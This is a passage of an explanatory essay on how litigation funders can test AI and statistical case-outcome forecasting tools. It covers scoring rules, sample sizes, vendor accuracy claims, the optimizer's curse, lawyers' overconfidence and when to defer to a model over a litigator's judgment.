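The analyst can mark each forecast with the Brier score, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0:

Brier score = (forecast − result)²

A forecast that gives the plaintiff a 90% chance of winning scores 0.01 if the plaintiff wins and 0.81 if the plaintiff loses. The analyst averages the scores over all the cases, and a lower average is better.

Accuracy is a cruder measure because it ignores confidence. Forecasts of 55% and 95% count as the same yes-or-no prediction, as *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out. Imagine three tools that forecast the same 20 claims, of which plaintiffs win 14:

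| Tool | Forecasts | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% for every claim | 70% | 0.21 |
| B | 95% for every claim | 70% | 0.27 |
| C | 90% for ten claims (nine won), 55% for ten (five won) | 70% | 0.17 |

All three tools predicted a win in every case, so they have the same accuracy. Tool B is so overconfident that the funder would have done better by writing 50% on every file, which scores 0.25. Tool A is perfectly calibrated, but only Tool C helps the funder choose between claims.

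Tool A's score is also the baseline that other tools should beat. Always forecasting the correct base rate *b* gives an expected score of *b*(1 − *b*), according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025). For a funder like Legalist, which wins two thirds of its cases, that is 0.22.

It would be a mistake to compare a score of 0.18 on debt claims with 0.22 on patent suits, because some cases are harder to call. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026), which scores forecasts about consumer complaints, splits the expected score into two parts:

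Expected Brier score = average of (forecast − true chance)² + average of true chance × (1 − true chance)

The second part measures how uncertain the cases were, so it is the same for every forecaster of those cases. The tool and the lawyers need to forecast the same cases so that this part cancels out when the analyst subtracts the lawyers' score from the tool's.

Suppose the tool gives a claim an 80% chance of success and the lawyers give it 60%. If the claim succeeds, the tool scores 0.04 and the lawyers 0.16. If it fails, the tool scores 0.64 and the lawyers 0.36. Over many such claims, the tool has the better (lower) average score only if plaintiffs win more than 70% of them. To check whether luck explains the difference, the analyst can draw random samples the same size as the list of cases, allowing repeats, and see how much the gap varies between samples.

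The Brier score changes little with a forecaster's skill at predicting rare events. *Pitfalls* gives the example of 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and another 50 with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts the second group perfectly but knows only the base rate for the first scores 0.125. A forecaster who knows only the base rates for both groups scores about 0.149. A funder worried about rare disasters, such as a client who forged the key document, would therefore learn little from a tool's average score about whether it can spot them.

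The paper also recommends reporting calibration and the logarithmic score, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The logarithmic score penalizes false certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does. A failed 99% forecast scores 4.6, twice the 2.3 for a failed 90% forecast, while the Brier scores are 0.98 and 0.81.

### How many cases a test needs

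Say that 30 of the claims that the tool put at 70% have now ended. If the tool is well calibrated, plaintiffs should have won about 21 of them, but luck alone can move that number a long way. The usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 30) ≈ 0.16

In a test on 30 cases, the margin of error is 16 percentage points either way, so anything from 16 to 26 wins is compatible with a true win rate of 70%. If the true rate were 60%, the funder would expect 18 wins, which is well within that range. The test would miss the difference about four times in five.

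Telling 60% from 70% reliably takes about 170 cases. "Reliably" has its conventional meaning here: a 5% risk of a false alarm if the true rate is 70% (the significance level), and an 80% chance of noticing if it is 60% (the power). The calculation is:

n = [(1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.7 − 0.6)]² ≈ 172

The number of cases needed rises steeply as the gap narrows. Distinguishing 50% from 70% takes about 44 cases, while distinguishing 65% from 70% would take about 675. A small funder may therefore have enough cases to detect a terrible tool, but is very unlikely to have enough to confirm that a tool is good.

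The tool must also have rated all 172 cases at about 70%. Legalist's 248 finished investments, from four funds, would be enough only if the tool had rated more than two thirds of them near that level.

An analyst can learn more from a small record by adding up all the forecasts, high and low, and comparing the total with the number of actual wins. Suppose the forecasts for 60 claims add up to 39 expected wins, and plaintiffs win 30. With a typical spread of forecasts, the margin of error is about seven wins, so a shortfall of nine suggests the forecasts are too high. The total can still be close to the actual number of wins when the tool overrates one kind of claim and underrates another.

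Commercial disputes are slow. In Tech.eu's *Legal AI startup Aavalynx raises £1.5M* (2026), Hanna Roos, who founded the legal analytics company Aavalynx, says the average dispute involving a state lasts 4.8 years. A contract claim between two companies may well end sooner, but a funder that finishes 20 claims a year at the 70% level would still need more than eight years to reach 172.

Few tools stay the same for the years it takes a firm's cases to finish. In 2022 Pre/Dicta claimed 86.7% accuracy on motions to dismiss. By November 2023 it had data on more than 3.5 million cases and had added three other types of motion, according to Dewey B Strategic's *Pre/Dicta Adds 3 New Motion Outcome Predictions and Doppelganger AI Capability* (2023). By August 2025 it had also begun to forecast appeals, LawNext reported. A firm that recorded forecasts in 2022 and got its last results in 2026 would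 have tested a version the company no longer sells. Drift may also have made those results a poor guide to how the old version would perform now. Many users therefore can't confirm from their own results that the current version works.

### Quicker evidence

Six funders with 30 results each could pool them to get 180, if they all used the same version of the same tool and the same definition of a win. They would have to share information about confidential claims with competitors, although a trustee could collect just the forecasts and results. Pooling also adds less evidence when many claims depend on the same legal question. For example, a thousand car finance claims that depend on one Supreme Court ruling are closer to one test of the tool than to a thousand.

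The same caution applies to repeated forecasts of one lawsuit. Lera and colleagues made a forecast at every filing but kept all the documents from a case together when they tuned their model. A funder that records ten forecasts of the manufacturer's claim learns how the tool responds to new documents, but it still has only one outcome to check them against.

A firm can test a tool faster on motions than on final outcomes, because a judge may rule on a motion to dismiss years before the case ends. Most litigation firms also see plenty of these motions. Pre/Dicta needs only a docket number, so a firm can get forecasts for cases it isn't involved in as well. It could pick about 115 pending motions at random from the courts where it practices, record the forecasts, and wait for the rulings. That sample is large enough to distinguish a true accuracy of 85% from 75%, with the same error rates as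 before.

Dan Rabinowitz, Pre/Dicta's founder, told LawNext that the tool's accuracy falls by only three points for brand-new judges, and that no attorney can match even that lower accuracy. Such a test could also check the comparison with attorneys if a few litigators wrote down their own predictions for the same motions. The result would apply only to motions, however, and a tool that predicts dismissals well may not help estimate whether the manufacturer will be paid.

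### Tests by outsiders

The most thorough independent comparison of commercial products tested their data rather than their forecasts. The ABA Journal's *Not all litigation analytics products are created equal* describes how 27 law librarians tested seven US litigation analytics products on 16 practical questions in 2019, with an update in 2020. One question was how many patent cases the law firm Irell & Manella had handled before a particular Delaware judge since 2007. Bloomberg Law returned none, Monitor Suite five, Docket Alarm six, Lex Machina 13 and Docket Navigator 14. Westlaw Edge returned 11, three or none, depending on the order in which the librarians applied the search filters.

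LawSites' *Legal Analytics Products Deliver Widely Divergent Results, Study Shows* (2019) traces part of the disagreement between products to the federal court records they use. These records contain typing errors, misleading case codes and inconsistent firm names, and when lawyers change firms, the data can attribute their old cases to the new firm. The products have changed since then, but any firm can repeat the test in an hour by asking a tool how many times the firm has appeared before a judge it knows well. A tool that gets the count wrong may still forecast well, but its makers should explain the error.

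A published audit of a commercial tool's forecasts in ordinary civil cases is much harder to find. A French trial came close in spring 2017, when judges at the appeal courts of Rennes and Douai tested Predictice, software that calculates likely compensation. The justice ministry concluded that the software as it stood offered judges no added value, because they already had good tools for analyzing case law. Artificial Lawyer objected in *French Magistrates See ‘No Additional Value’ in Predictive Legal AI* (2017) that this overlooked the time such software could save. The ministry's statement included no figure for how close the software's amounts came to the courts' awards, which is what a funder would most want to know.

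Licoppe and Dumoulin (2019), in *Le travail des juges et les algorithmes de traitement de la jurisprudence*, interviewed four of the eight judges who took part in the trial at one court. Each had tried the software on their own, some with test searches and one with pending files. Many of the judges had computers so old that they saw only a degraded version of the interface. Under these poor conditions, the trial recorded whether a few judges liked the product.

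Juri Says, a free academic system that predicts decisions of the European Court of Human Rights, has been more open. Its makers retrain it every month and publish its accuracy, which was 73% over the year before its launch, according to the University of Groningen's *Computer predicts court decisions* (2020). But COHUBICOL's *JURI SAYS*, a profile based on research from October 2021, found that the site showed each prediction only after the judgment had come out, so visitors had to trust that the model had not seen the result. The profile is part of a survey of 30 legal technologies by Diver, McBride and colleagues (2022). It isn't fully independent either, since Masha Medvedeva helped to build Juri Says and co-wrote the survey.

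National Law Review published its three forecasts in the *Chatrie* case before the ruling, along with the full instructions, so anyone can repeat the test on another case. A buyer can't use the results to choose a product, because National Law Review didn't disclose which product made which forecast. Nobody can calculate a Brier score from them either, because it asked for confidence as high, medium or low rather than as a probability.

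### What to ask a vendor

Vendors usually disclose a percentage and little else. Theo Ai, whose tool Mustang Litigation Funding uses, has said that its dataset was "backtested against litigation funders", according to Legal IT Insider's *Start-up Corner*. Backtesting means running a tool on past cases, so a buyer needs to know what kept the outcomes out of the files the tool was given. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports an accuracy of 85% on Mustang's cases, compared with an estimated 60% to 65% for the alternative. That estimate is weaker evidence than a record of forecasts. If the test covered 40 cases, the 85% would have a margin of error of 11 percentage points. If 85% of those cases ended in a payment, someone who always predicted a payment would have been just as accurate.

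Theo's chief executive, Patrick Ip, gave a figure of 95.6% in Bloomberg Government's *AI Is Disrupting Mass Torts With the Promise of Lower Costs*. That figure may refer to a different task or a later version, and a funder can't use either number without knowing which.

Medvedeva and McBride, whose survey of 171 papers found so few real forecasts, wrote a checklist for people who build these systems. They recommend using data that suit the task, considering how to explain the system's output, and designing the evaluation around the intended use. A buyer can use the same checklist to ask whether every document in the test existed before the decision, and whether a lawyer can see what the estimate is based on. Theo cites the documents behind each report, which helps a lawyer check the facts, though not the percentage. A buyer can also ask whether the test used claims like the funder's, at the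 stage when the funder has to decide. The buyer should also ask for the number of cases, the base rate and the Brier score, and whether the vendor tested the version now on sale.

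## From a predicted probability to a funding decision

Even a tool that passes every test gives the funder only a probability, and the funder still has to decide whether to pay for the case. Take a claim somewhat larger than the manufacturer's. The funder would invest $2 million and receive $8 million on a win and nothing on a loss, so its expected gain is:

Expected gain = P(win) × $8 million − $2 million

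The funder breaks even at a 25% chance of winning. At a predicted 40%, it expects to gain $1.2 million, but if the true chance is 22%, it should expect to lose $240,000.

A forecasting error costs a funder money mainly when it changes the decision. Suppose the tool gives 40% to a claim whose true chance of winning is 60%. The forecast is 20 points off, but the funder still backs the claim and does better than it expected. If the tool gives 30% to a claim whose true chance is 22%, the forecast is only eight points off, but the funder backs a claim it should have declined. A funder testing a tool should therefore look most closely at forecasts near its break-even point.

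In many countries, though usually not in the US, the loser also pays the winner's legal costs. If the funder would owe $500,000 on a loss, the calculation becomes:

Expected gain = P(win) × $8 million − $2 million − [1 − P(win)] × $0.5 million

The break-even point rises to 2.5 / 8.5, or about 29%. A claim with a 40% chance is now worth $900,000 to the funder, and one with a 22% chance loses $630,000. Funders can insure against this liability, but the insurance may fall short. Rose (2026) reports in *Listed litigation funder goes into run-off after string of losses* that Litigation Capital Management (LCM), a funder listed in London, lost one case with no insurance against the costs award and another with too little.

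### What the probability leaves out

The $8 million is also a forecast. If the claimant wins but the court awards half the expected damages, and the funder's payment also halves, the funder needs a 50% chance of winning to break even instead of 25%, before counting the other side's costs. Funding contracts often reduce this effect. According to Burford Capital's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report for 2025, the company typically gets its capital back first, plus some mix of interest, a multiple of that capital and a percentage of the proceeds.

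The size of a funder's wins can matter more than their number. Burford had 71 investments that produced proceeds in 2024 and 69 in 2025, according to MarketBeat. Its net realized gains still fell from $327 million to $158 million (Burford Capital, *Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Financial Results*, 2026) because it had fewer very large wins.

The annual return also depends on how long the case takes. An expected gain of $1.2 million on $2 million is a 60% return, which is about 17% a year over three years but 8% over six. One of Burford's short investments returned only 25% in total, but at a rate of about 40% a year. Burford Capital's *Burford Reports 3Q26 and YTD26 Financial Results* (2026) reports a 12x return on a case that the company first backed in 2015 and collected on in autumn 2026. If Burford had spent all the money in 2015, that would be about 25% a year, a lower annual rate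 than the short investment earned.

Cases also go over budget. If this one costs $3 million, the break-even point, leaving out the other side's costs, rises to 37.5%. The funder may still be right to pay the third million, because the first $2 million is already spent and another $1 million buys a 40% chance of $8 million. It can make a sensible decision at each stage and still end up with an expected gain of $200,000 on a claim that initially looked worth $1.2 million.

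Finally, the winning side still has to collect the money. In March 2026 Omni Bridgeway, a funder listed in Australia, held investments valued at about A$478 million that had already led to awards or final judgments. It did not count them as completed, because it waits until the cash has arrived or is almost certain to arrive soon, according to its *Investment Portfolio at 31 Mar 2026* (2026).

Modest problems of this kind add up. Suppose the tool's 40% is exactly right, but the funder's payment on a win is $7 million, the chance of collecting it is 80%, the case costs $2.5 million, and a loss costs another $500,000:

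0.4 × 0.8 × $7 million − $2.5 million − 0.6 × $0.5 million = −$0.56 million

The funder should expect to lose more than half a million dollars on a claim that the tool forecast perfectly.

### The optimizer's curse

A funder with more applications than it can fund will naturally pick the claims with the highest scores. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, explain why this leads to disappointment. An option can rank first because it is good or because its estimate is too high, so the highest-ranked options tend to be overestimated even if the estimates are right on average. In their simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option overestimates its value by 0.85 on average.

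If 100 claims each have a true 25% chance of winning, and a tool's errors have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the ten highest scores will average about 42%. A funder that backs those ten claims will expect about four wins but will typically get two or three, because each claim still has a 25% chance. With the $500,000 liability for costs, the funder will expect to gain about $1.1 million per claim but will lose an average of $375,000 per claim.

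The scores average 25% across all 100 claims, so checking the total number of wins wouldn't reveal the problem. If the scores were well calibrated for the claims the funder sees, the highest-scoring claims would, on average, win as often as predicted.

The curse also causes less disappointment when the options' true values are further apart. Smith and Winkler found this in simulations, and the main result held when they corrected an error in the simulations in 2007.

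### Shrinking the scores

The remedy is to move every score toward the base rate. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and Smith and Winkler describe the Bayesian methods behind it as "disciplined skepticism". In its simplest form:

Adjusted score = base rate + k × (score − base rate)

k = (spread of true chances)² / [(spread of true chances)² + (size of errors)²]

The spread of true chances and the error in the scores are both measured as standard deviations. If every claim has the same true chance, k is 0 and every score shrinks to the base rate. If the spread and the error are both 10 points, k is 0.5, so with a base rate of 25%, a score of 60% becomes 42.5%.

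This is how the ten highest-scoring claims out of 100 would do, with errors of 10 points, a base rate of 25% and the liability for costs:

| Spread of true chances | k | Average score of the top ten | Their true win rate | Average result per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 42% | 25% | −$375,000 |
| 5 points | 0.2 | 44% | 29% | −$50,000 |
| 10 points | 0.5 | 49% | 37% | +$660,000 |

In the last row the tool is worth having, even though its top scores are 12 points too high. Shrinking the scores keeps the claims in the same order but changes how many are worth backing. A claim needs a raw score of about 34% to break even when k is 0.5, and about 47% when k is 0.2.

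To choose k, a funder must know the base rate for the claims that reach it, how much their true chances vary, and how large the tool's errors are. It can't observe the last two directly, but it can estimate k by plotting the results of finished claims against their scores, because k is roughly the slope of the best-fitting line. A precise estimate takes many claims. With 172 finished claims and the spread in the last row of the table, the margin of error on k is about 0.46 either way, so an estimate of 0.5 would be compatible with nearly any value from 0 to 1. Omni Bridgeway has completed more than 800 investments, and even a record of that size, with a score for every claim, would leave a margin of about 0.21.

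Most funders will therefore have to choose k by judgment. A low value seems safer for a new tool, because a funder that sets k too low passes up some good claims, while one that sets it too high pays for bad ones.

Burford Capital makes a similar correction. Its staff investigate each claim, run it through a probabilistic model that draws on data the company has collected since 2009, and send it to a committee of senior staff. When the company reports the proceeds it expects from its investments, it adjusts the model's figures by an "experience factor" based on how accurate the modeling has been. This kind of adjustment can make the total more accurate, but it won't identify the overrated claims unless the company calculates it separately for high and low forecasts.

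Incentives can make the curse worse. Burford Capital (2025) told shareholders that it now bases employees' goals on the proceeds its model predicts. This is better than rewarding them for the amount they invest, because it takes expected returns into account. But it also gives employees a reason to favor claims with high predicted proceeds, including those the model overvalues, and they may not find out which those were for years.

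### Claims that other funders have refused

A claimant usually approaches several funders, and once one agrees to fund the claim, it is no longer available to the others. The claims still available are, on average, worse than all the claims that claimants brought to funders.

Suppose half of all claims are strong, with a 40% chance of winning, and half are weak, with a 15% chance. Each funder accepts 60% of the strong claims and 20% of the weak ones. The average chance of winning for a claim nobody has reviewed is 27.5%, above the 25% break-even point in the example without costs. It falls to about 23% after one refusal and 20% after two. A tool that uses only the court file would give the claim the same score each time, because the file doesn't include the refusals.

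The numbers are invented and depend on two assumptions, that funders refuse claims on their merits and that they judge them independently. Often neither is true. Burford rarely invests less than $5 million, so the next funder would learn nothing about a case from Burford's refusal of a $2 million request. The next funder can ask who has seen the claim and why they declined, though claimants have an obvious reason to be vague.

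Funders that search for claims themselves are less exposed, because the owners of those claims haven't necessarily approached another funder first. Legalist does this with its docket search, and Burford has built an AI tool that screens newly filed US lawsuits for possible investments, according to Sievwright, Halmy and colleagues (2026), in *Shareholder letter*.

The same problem affects investors who buy existing investments from funders. As Sievwright and colleagues acknowledge, these buyers can't see much of the confidential information about a case. They therefore have good reason to suspect that the seller is keeping the best claims. Their low offers may be a rational response to that risk, although Sievwright and colleagues complain that the offers are irrationally low and blame buyers' fear of sudden losses.

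### Errors shared across a portfolio

Funders spread their money across many claims so that good and bad luck even out. Suppose a funder backs 50 unrelated claims, each with a predicted 40% chance of winning, on the terms that break even at 29%. If the forecasts are right, there is about a 5% chance that it wins 14 or fewer and loses money overall. With 500 claims, the chance of an overall loss is practically zero.

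But the same model produced all of the forecasts, and it may be wrong about all of them in the same direction. It might have learned from cases that went to judgment, for example, when most of the funder's claims will settle. For a true win rate around *p*, the uncertainty in the portfolio's overall win rate is roughly:

Variance of win rate = p(1 − p) / n + s²

Here *n* is the number of claims and *s* is the standard deviation of the error they share. Adding claims reduces the first part, which is luck, but has no effect on the second. If *s* is 10 points, the chance of an overall loss is about 18% with 50 claims and about 15% with 500, so the funder's diversification has removed much less risk than it appears to.

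A fault in a model is easy to miss because it could affect claims that have nothing else in common, such as a patent suit in Texas and an arbitration in Singapore. The car finance claims, by contrast, visibly depended on one legal question. Burford monitors links of that sort, and reports that its largest group of related claims, apart from one dispute with Argentina, made up about 5% of the value of its investments at the end of 2025. That figure wouldn't reflect a fault in a model, but Burford separately warns investors that an inaccurate model could seriously harm its business.

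The risk might also extend across funders, though this is inference rather than documented fact. Funders that used the same tool, or tools built from the same court records, would compete for the same overrated claims. To win them, they would accept a smaller share of the proceeds, so they would be paid least for the claims the tool had most overrated. An investor in five such funders would be less diversified than the number of funders suggests. A second funder's refusal would also be less informative, because it might only repeat the first funder's mistake.

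### Funders' published results

Listed funders publish results, which give some idea of how much room for error they have. The results can't show how well a model works, because both staff and models assess the same claims.

Omni Bridgeway's *FY26 Results* (2026) reports that its 80 full and partial completions in the year to June 2026 returned 2.3 times the money invested, compared with a long-run figure of 2.4. It also puts the company's rate of "legal and financial success", as the company defines it, above 75%. If the unsuccessful investments returned nothing, the successful ones must have returned about three times their cost, so the company would break even at a success rate near 33%, before running costs. A funder with those results could survive some seriously overoptimistic forecasts.

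The company also reports a "fair value conversion" of 105% across the same 80 completions, which appears to mean that those cases brought in 5% more than the company had valued them at. This is about as close as a funder's accounts come to a test of its forecasts. But valuing these cases accurately is easier than predicting the outcome of a new claim if the company updates its valuations as cases progress and the outcome becomes clearer.

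Litigation Capital Management (LCM) had much less room to absorb losses. In the year to June 2025 it won six cases and lost six, and had lost three more that were under appeal, according to Legal Futures' *Litigation funder’s share price crashes as case losses stack up*. LCM's *Full year audited results for the year ended 30 June 2025* (2025) reported a total loss of A$82.0 million, but also that concluded cases had returned 1.8 times the money invested. That multiple excluded cases lost at trial but still under appeal, so it looked healthy while losses were building up.

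The following year, seven of the eight investments that concluded were losses. LCM had invested A$38.0 million of its own money in the eight and got A$1.1 million back, according to Litigation Capital Management's *Full year results for the year ended June 2026* (2026). Its total loss after tax was A$165.7 million, and it has stopped making new investments. The company told investors that it had put a lot of capital into a small number of cases.

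Over the two years, LCM won 7 of 20 concluded cases. If each case had had a two-thirds chance of success, like Legalist's investments, the probability of seven wins or fewer would be about 1 in 270. So either LCM's cases were weaker than that or it was very unlucky. A shared error in how LCM judged claims would produce this pattern, whether software or people made it. But a few funders will have terrible runs by chance, and LCM is an example here because it failed.

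Burford's experience shows how much can depend on one case. It financed investors who won a $16.1 billion judgment against Argentina over the seizure of the oil company YPF. In their letter on the 2025 results, Sievwright and colleagues wrote that "statistically the odds are in our favor" on appeal, but gave no figure. The appeals court reversed the judgment on March 27, 2026. Burford had valued its interest at $1.7 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Burford Capital’s Court Loss Puts Focus on Financial Options* (2026). It reported a loss of $1.6 billion for the quarter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Burford Says YPF Court Loss Caused $2.4 Billion Asset Drop* (2026).

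The reversal shows why a funder shouldn't rely on a forecast alone when so much money depends on one ruling. The forecast may still have been sound, since a party with a 70% chance of winning loses three times in ten. Burford had sold part of its entitlement to other investors before the court decided the appeal. Burford Capital's *Burford Reports 1Q26 Financial Results* (2026) puts its cash receipts from the case at $236 million, including more than $100 million in profit, and Burford keeps that money even if Argentina never pays.

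## When deferring to a tool is justified

Suppose the tool gives the manufacturer a 70% chance of winning, and an experienced litigator who has read the file estimates 50%. The funder can defer to the tool and use 70%, or weigh the two estimates and choose a number in between. It can also ask the litigator to reread the file to find out why the estimates differ, and then use the litigator's final estimate.

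Rereading a file when the tool and the litigator disagree is the easiest form of deference to justify. If rereading a file costs $5,000, and one rereading in ten finds a mistake worth $200,000, each rereading is worth $20,000 on average, even if the tool is less accurate than the litigator. The funder should reread files when the tool is more optimistic than the litigator as well as when it is more pessimistic, because checking in only one direction would bias the funder's estimates in that direction.

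Deference needs a much longer argument:

1. The tool is more accurate than the professional on cases of a certain kind.
2. The case at hand is of that kind.
3. The professional's extra information does not improve the estimate.
4. Letting the professional override the tool does more harm than good.

Greater accuracy isn't enough by itself, because a less accurate forecaster can still add something. If the tool and the litigator make unrelated errors, and neither is biased, the best weight for the tool is:

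Weight on tool = (litigator's error)² / [(litigator's error)² + (tool's error)²]

If the litigator's estimate is typically off by 20 percentage points and the tool's by 10, the tool gets a weight of 0.8. The combined estimate is then 66%, with a typical error of about 9 points, which is slightly better than the tool alone. The advantage shrinks if the litigator and the tool tend to make the same mistakes. With these numbers, once the correlation between their errors reaches 0.5, the litigator's estimate should get no weight and the funder might as well use the tool's 70%.

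Lawyers may be poor at deciding how much weight to give another estimate alongside their own. In *Predicting Civil Jury Verdicts* (Jacobson, Dobbs‐Marsh and colleagues, 2011), pairs of law students and pairs of trial attorneys estimated actual jury verdicts. Seeing a partner's estimates made people more accurate, but they gave those estimates too little weight, and the experienced attorneys gave them less than the students did. A funder could avoid this problem by deciding in advance how much weight to give the tool's estimate and the lawyer's.

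### Lawyers' forecasts of their own cases

*Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues, 2010), the largest US study of lawyers' forecasts, followed 481 litigators in 44 states, about 70% of them in civil cases. Each lawyer picked a case due for trial within 6 to 12 months, stated a minimum goal for it, and estimated the chance of meeting or exceeding that goal. The estimates averaged 64%, and 57% of the lawyers had met their goals when the cases ended, whether by trial, settlement or otherwise.

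The average gap of seven points is fairly modest, but the forecasts were much worse at the extremes. The 65 least confident lawyers gave themselves a 27% chance on average and succeeded 48% of the time. Those who were 86% to 100% confident succeeded only 70% of the time, according to UCI News' *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*. Between these two groups, confidence rose by at least 59 points and success by only 22. This makes *k* roughly a third in the shrinkage formula for funding decisions, so a funder should move a lawyer's estimate about two thirds of the way toward the base rate. A tool has to beat the corrected estimate, since the correction is free.

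The most overoptimistic civil lawyers were those representing plaintiffs, the side funders usually back. They expected to succeed 65% of the time but succeeded only 52% of the time. Civil defense lawyers also expected 65% and achieved 63%.

Lawyers with more than ten years in practice were no better calibrated than the rest, and asking lawyers to list reasons why they might fail did not reduce their overconfidence. Their failure to learn may be partly because they remember their results as better than they were. After their cases ended, 66% said they had achieved their goals, nine percentage points more than actually had, and two thirds of those who had fallen short were pleased with the outcome.

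The study has limitations. Lawyers chose which case to discuss, and 331 of the 859 who gave an initial forecast dropped out of the analysis because courts postponed their trials. Their goals also varied, so a lawyer who missed an ambitious goal may still have won the case.

*Let's Not Make a Deal* (Kiser, Asher and McShane, 2008) examined whether parties who rejected a settlement offer did better afterward, using 2,054 California civil cases that went to trial or arbitration after negotiations failed. In 61% of them, the plaintiff got no more than the defendant had last offered, at an average cost of $43,100. Defendants had to pay at least as much as the plaintiff had last demanded in only 24% of cases, but this cost them $1.14 million on average.

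Kiser and colleagues call these outcomes decision errors, but a sensible decision can have the same result. A plaintiff with a 40% chance of winning $4 million should probably refuse $1 million, despite a 60% chance of getting nothing. The averages in the study imply that the mean award was about $536,000, compared with a mean last offer of $112,000 and a mean last demand of $667,000. Before legal fees, both plaintiffs and defendants therefore gained as groups by refusing the other side's last proposal. A few huge awards dominate these averages, and fees would wipe out the gain in many cases. Even so, the 61% is weak evidence that plaintiffs' lawyers forecast badly. The study also covers only cases that didn't settle, where the two sides' forecasts were probably further apart than usual.

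### Bias toward one's own side

In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) assigned sides at random, ruling out the explanation that lawyers are overoptimistic because they take cases they already believe in. In a classroom exercise, 391 law students worked in groups of three on a mock Supreme Court argument about insider trading. One student argued for the government, one argued for the defendant, and one played a justice. Afterward, each student predicted who would win.

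About half of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 20% of those who had argued for the defendant. In most of the classes, students had known their roles for 40 minutes or less. Reminding some students in writing to answer as neutral observers had no detectable effect.

Jeklic (2023), in *Can you trust your lawyer's call?*, found a similar bias in estimates of award size. Among 166 participants who each advised one side of the same dispute, the claimant's advisers expected an award 69% higher than the defendant's advisers did. Warning people about the bias, or asking them to consider the other side's perspective, reduced the gap but didn't close it.

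These experiments show that an advocate's forecast needs checking, though a tool isn't the only way to check it. In Spamann's exercise, 40% of the students who played justices predicted a government win, which put them between the two sets of advocates. A colleague who has never argued the case could also give the funder a less partisan estimate.

### Lawyers and models on the same cases

Direct comparisons are rarer, and the two best known are now mostly of historical interest. The first is the 2002 Supreme Court contest, in which Ruger's algorithm predicted 75% of outcomes correctly, against 59% for individual experts. These were genuine forecasts, since the researchers posted every prediction online before oral argument. Martin, Quinn and colleagues (2004), in *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making*, explain that the algorithm was trained on all 628 cases that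 the same nine justices had already decided. For each justice, it followed a short series of yes-or-no questions on factors such as the lower court, the type of party and the area of law.

The experts could use any information they liked, including the briefs and the justices' earlier opinions. They predicted individual votes slightly better than the algorithm (68% against 67%), but they did worst on Justice O'Connor, whose vote often decided the case. Only 12 of the 83 experts were practicing appellate attorneys, and the rest were academics. The contest covered 68 cases, and Martin and colleagues warn that another term might have produced different results.

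The second comparison is closer to a funder's work because it used complaints, which exist at the start of a lawsuit. *ClassActionPrediction* (Semo, Bernsohn and colleagues, 2022) compared a language model with human experts on 200 US class action complaints. The model was right 63% of the time and the humans 53%. Always predicting a loss would have been right about 51% of the time across the full dataset. On the cases where the humans felt confident, they were right 60% of the time and the model 67%. The model was also better calibrated. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 17.5 for the humans.

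However, the humans were final-year law students and employees of Darrow, the legal technology company that ran the study. None of them could question a client. The researchers also split the cases at random instead of by date, which may have inflated the model's results.

The definition of winning is a bigger problem. Semo and colleagues counted every settlement as a win and every uncontested dismissal as a loss, and these two outcomes made up 91% of the dataset. The humans mostly had to guess whether a case would end in a recorded settlement or an uncontested dismissal, which is a strange question for a lawyer used to judging whether a claim is sound.

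Current models are far stronger than the models in either study, and they may well forecast better than most litigators. But neither study compared a model with the lawyers handling the cases, and a funder needs that comparison before it replaces their estimates.

### Whether the case is of the tested kind

A tool that predicts better than experts on average can still do worse on an identifiable group of cases. *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Kim, Ruger and colleagues, 2004) reports that Ruger's algorithm did particularly well on economic disputes, while the experts did better on cases about the courts' own powers. One such case, *Breuer v. Jim's Concrete*, was about whether a defendant could move a case from state to federal court when a statute allowed the plaintiff to sue in either. The algorithm predicted a 5–4 reversal. All three experts correctly predicted that the justices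 would affirm 9–0, probably because they had read the statute and the precedents.

There were only eight such cases, so the pattern could be luck. It is still plausible, because a narrow point of procedure depends on the wording of a rule, which was not part of the algorithm's input. If the manufacturer's claim depends on one unusual clause, a funder should be equally wary of a tool that does not take the contract into account.

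The funder also has to decide what "cases of this kind" means. The manufacturer's claim could be grouped with other contract claims, late delivery claims, claims by small companies, or claims in the same state. The tool may have a good record on contract claims generally but no record on late deliveries. Cases in a narrower group resemble the claim more closely, but there are fewer of them, so the group's win rate and the tool's measured accuracy are less certain.

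A tool's confidence can help to identify the cases in which deferring to it is justified. In the model by Lera and colleagues, for example, near-certain forecasts were far more reliable than middling ones. A funder could reasonably defer to such a model's near-certain forecasts and have a lawyer assess the rest.

### Meehl and the broken leg

The argument that a professional's extra information adds little goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' judgments with simple statistical formulas on questions such as whether a prisoner would violate parole. The formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. In a later preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that by 1996 there were 136 such studies, and no more than 5% favored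 the clinician.

In a 1966 review, another psychologist, Jack Sawyer, found that clinicians had no advantage over formulas even when they had extra information, such as interviews. Meeting the client may not give a litigator an advantage either. Faust (1989), in *Data integration in legal evaluations*, explains why more information can fail to help. People often struggle to see how just two or three facts interact, and a simple formula can usually reproduce judgments that experts believe to be complex. A litigator who has spent a week with the file may therefore feel much surer of the estimate without having made it more accurate.

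Meehl also gave the best-known example of a fact that should override a formula. A formula predicts from a professor's habits that the professor will very probably go to the movies tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula, because the injury's effect is obvious and the formula has no input for it. Broken legs are too rare to have affected the data.

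In the manufacturer's case, the broken leg might be a key witness's changed account. The warehouse manager was going to testify that the goods left on time, but this morning told the manufacturer's lawyer that the shipping records are false and the goods left three weeks late. No court document mentions this, so the tool still gives 70%.

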